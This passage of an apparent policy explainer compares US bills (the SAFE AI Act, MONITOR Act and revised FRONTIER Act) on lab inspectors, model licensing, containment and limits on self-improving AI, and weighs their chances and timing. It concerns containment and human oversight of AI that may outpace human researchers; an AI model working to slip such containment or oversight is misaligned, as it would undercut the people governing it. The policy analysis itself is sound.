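| Inspectors inside labs | SAFE AI Act | Uncertain |
| Licenses to release models | MONITOR Act | Poor |
| Limits on self-improvement | SAFE AI Act | Poor, but better than for Khanna's ban |
| A new crime against humanity | None known | Very poor |

In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, sought to add containment language to the FRONTIER Act after the Hugging Face attack. Trahan has since revised that bill, and Jay Obernolte, the original Republican partner on it, has not formally joined the new version. The revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws, and the SAFE and MONITOR bills don't override them either, so California could still pause self-improving AI even if Congress passed one of the three.

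The SAFE AI Act is the most realistic path to something like Khanna's central ban. Its new discussion draft would let the Commerce Department's testing center limit how fast a lab's models gain capabilities and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that the center could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Unlike Khanna, the sponsors would let officials decide whether to do so, so a Republican could vote for the bill without voting for a ban. But an administration that opposed limits could decline to impose any.

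The SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, but it would need many more Republican votes to pass. It might also take effect too late. The commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most other measures would begin only 18 months after the bill became law. If Trump signed it in June 2027, they would begin in December 2028. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect AI systems to outperform the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development.
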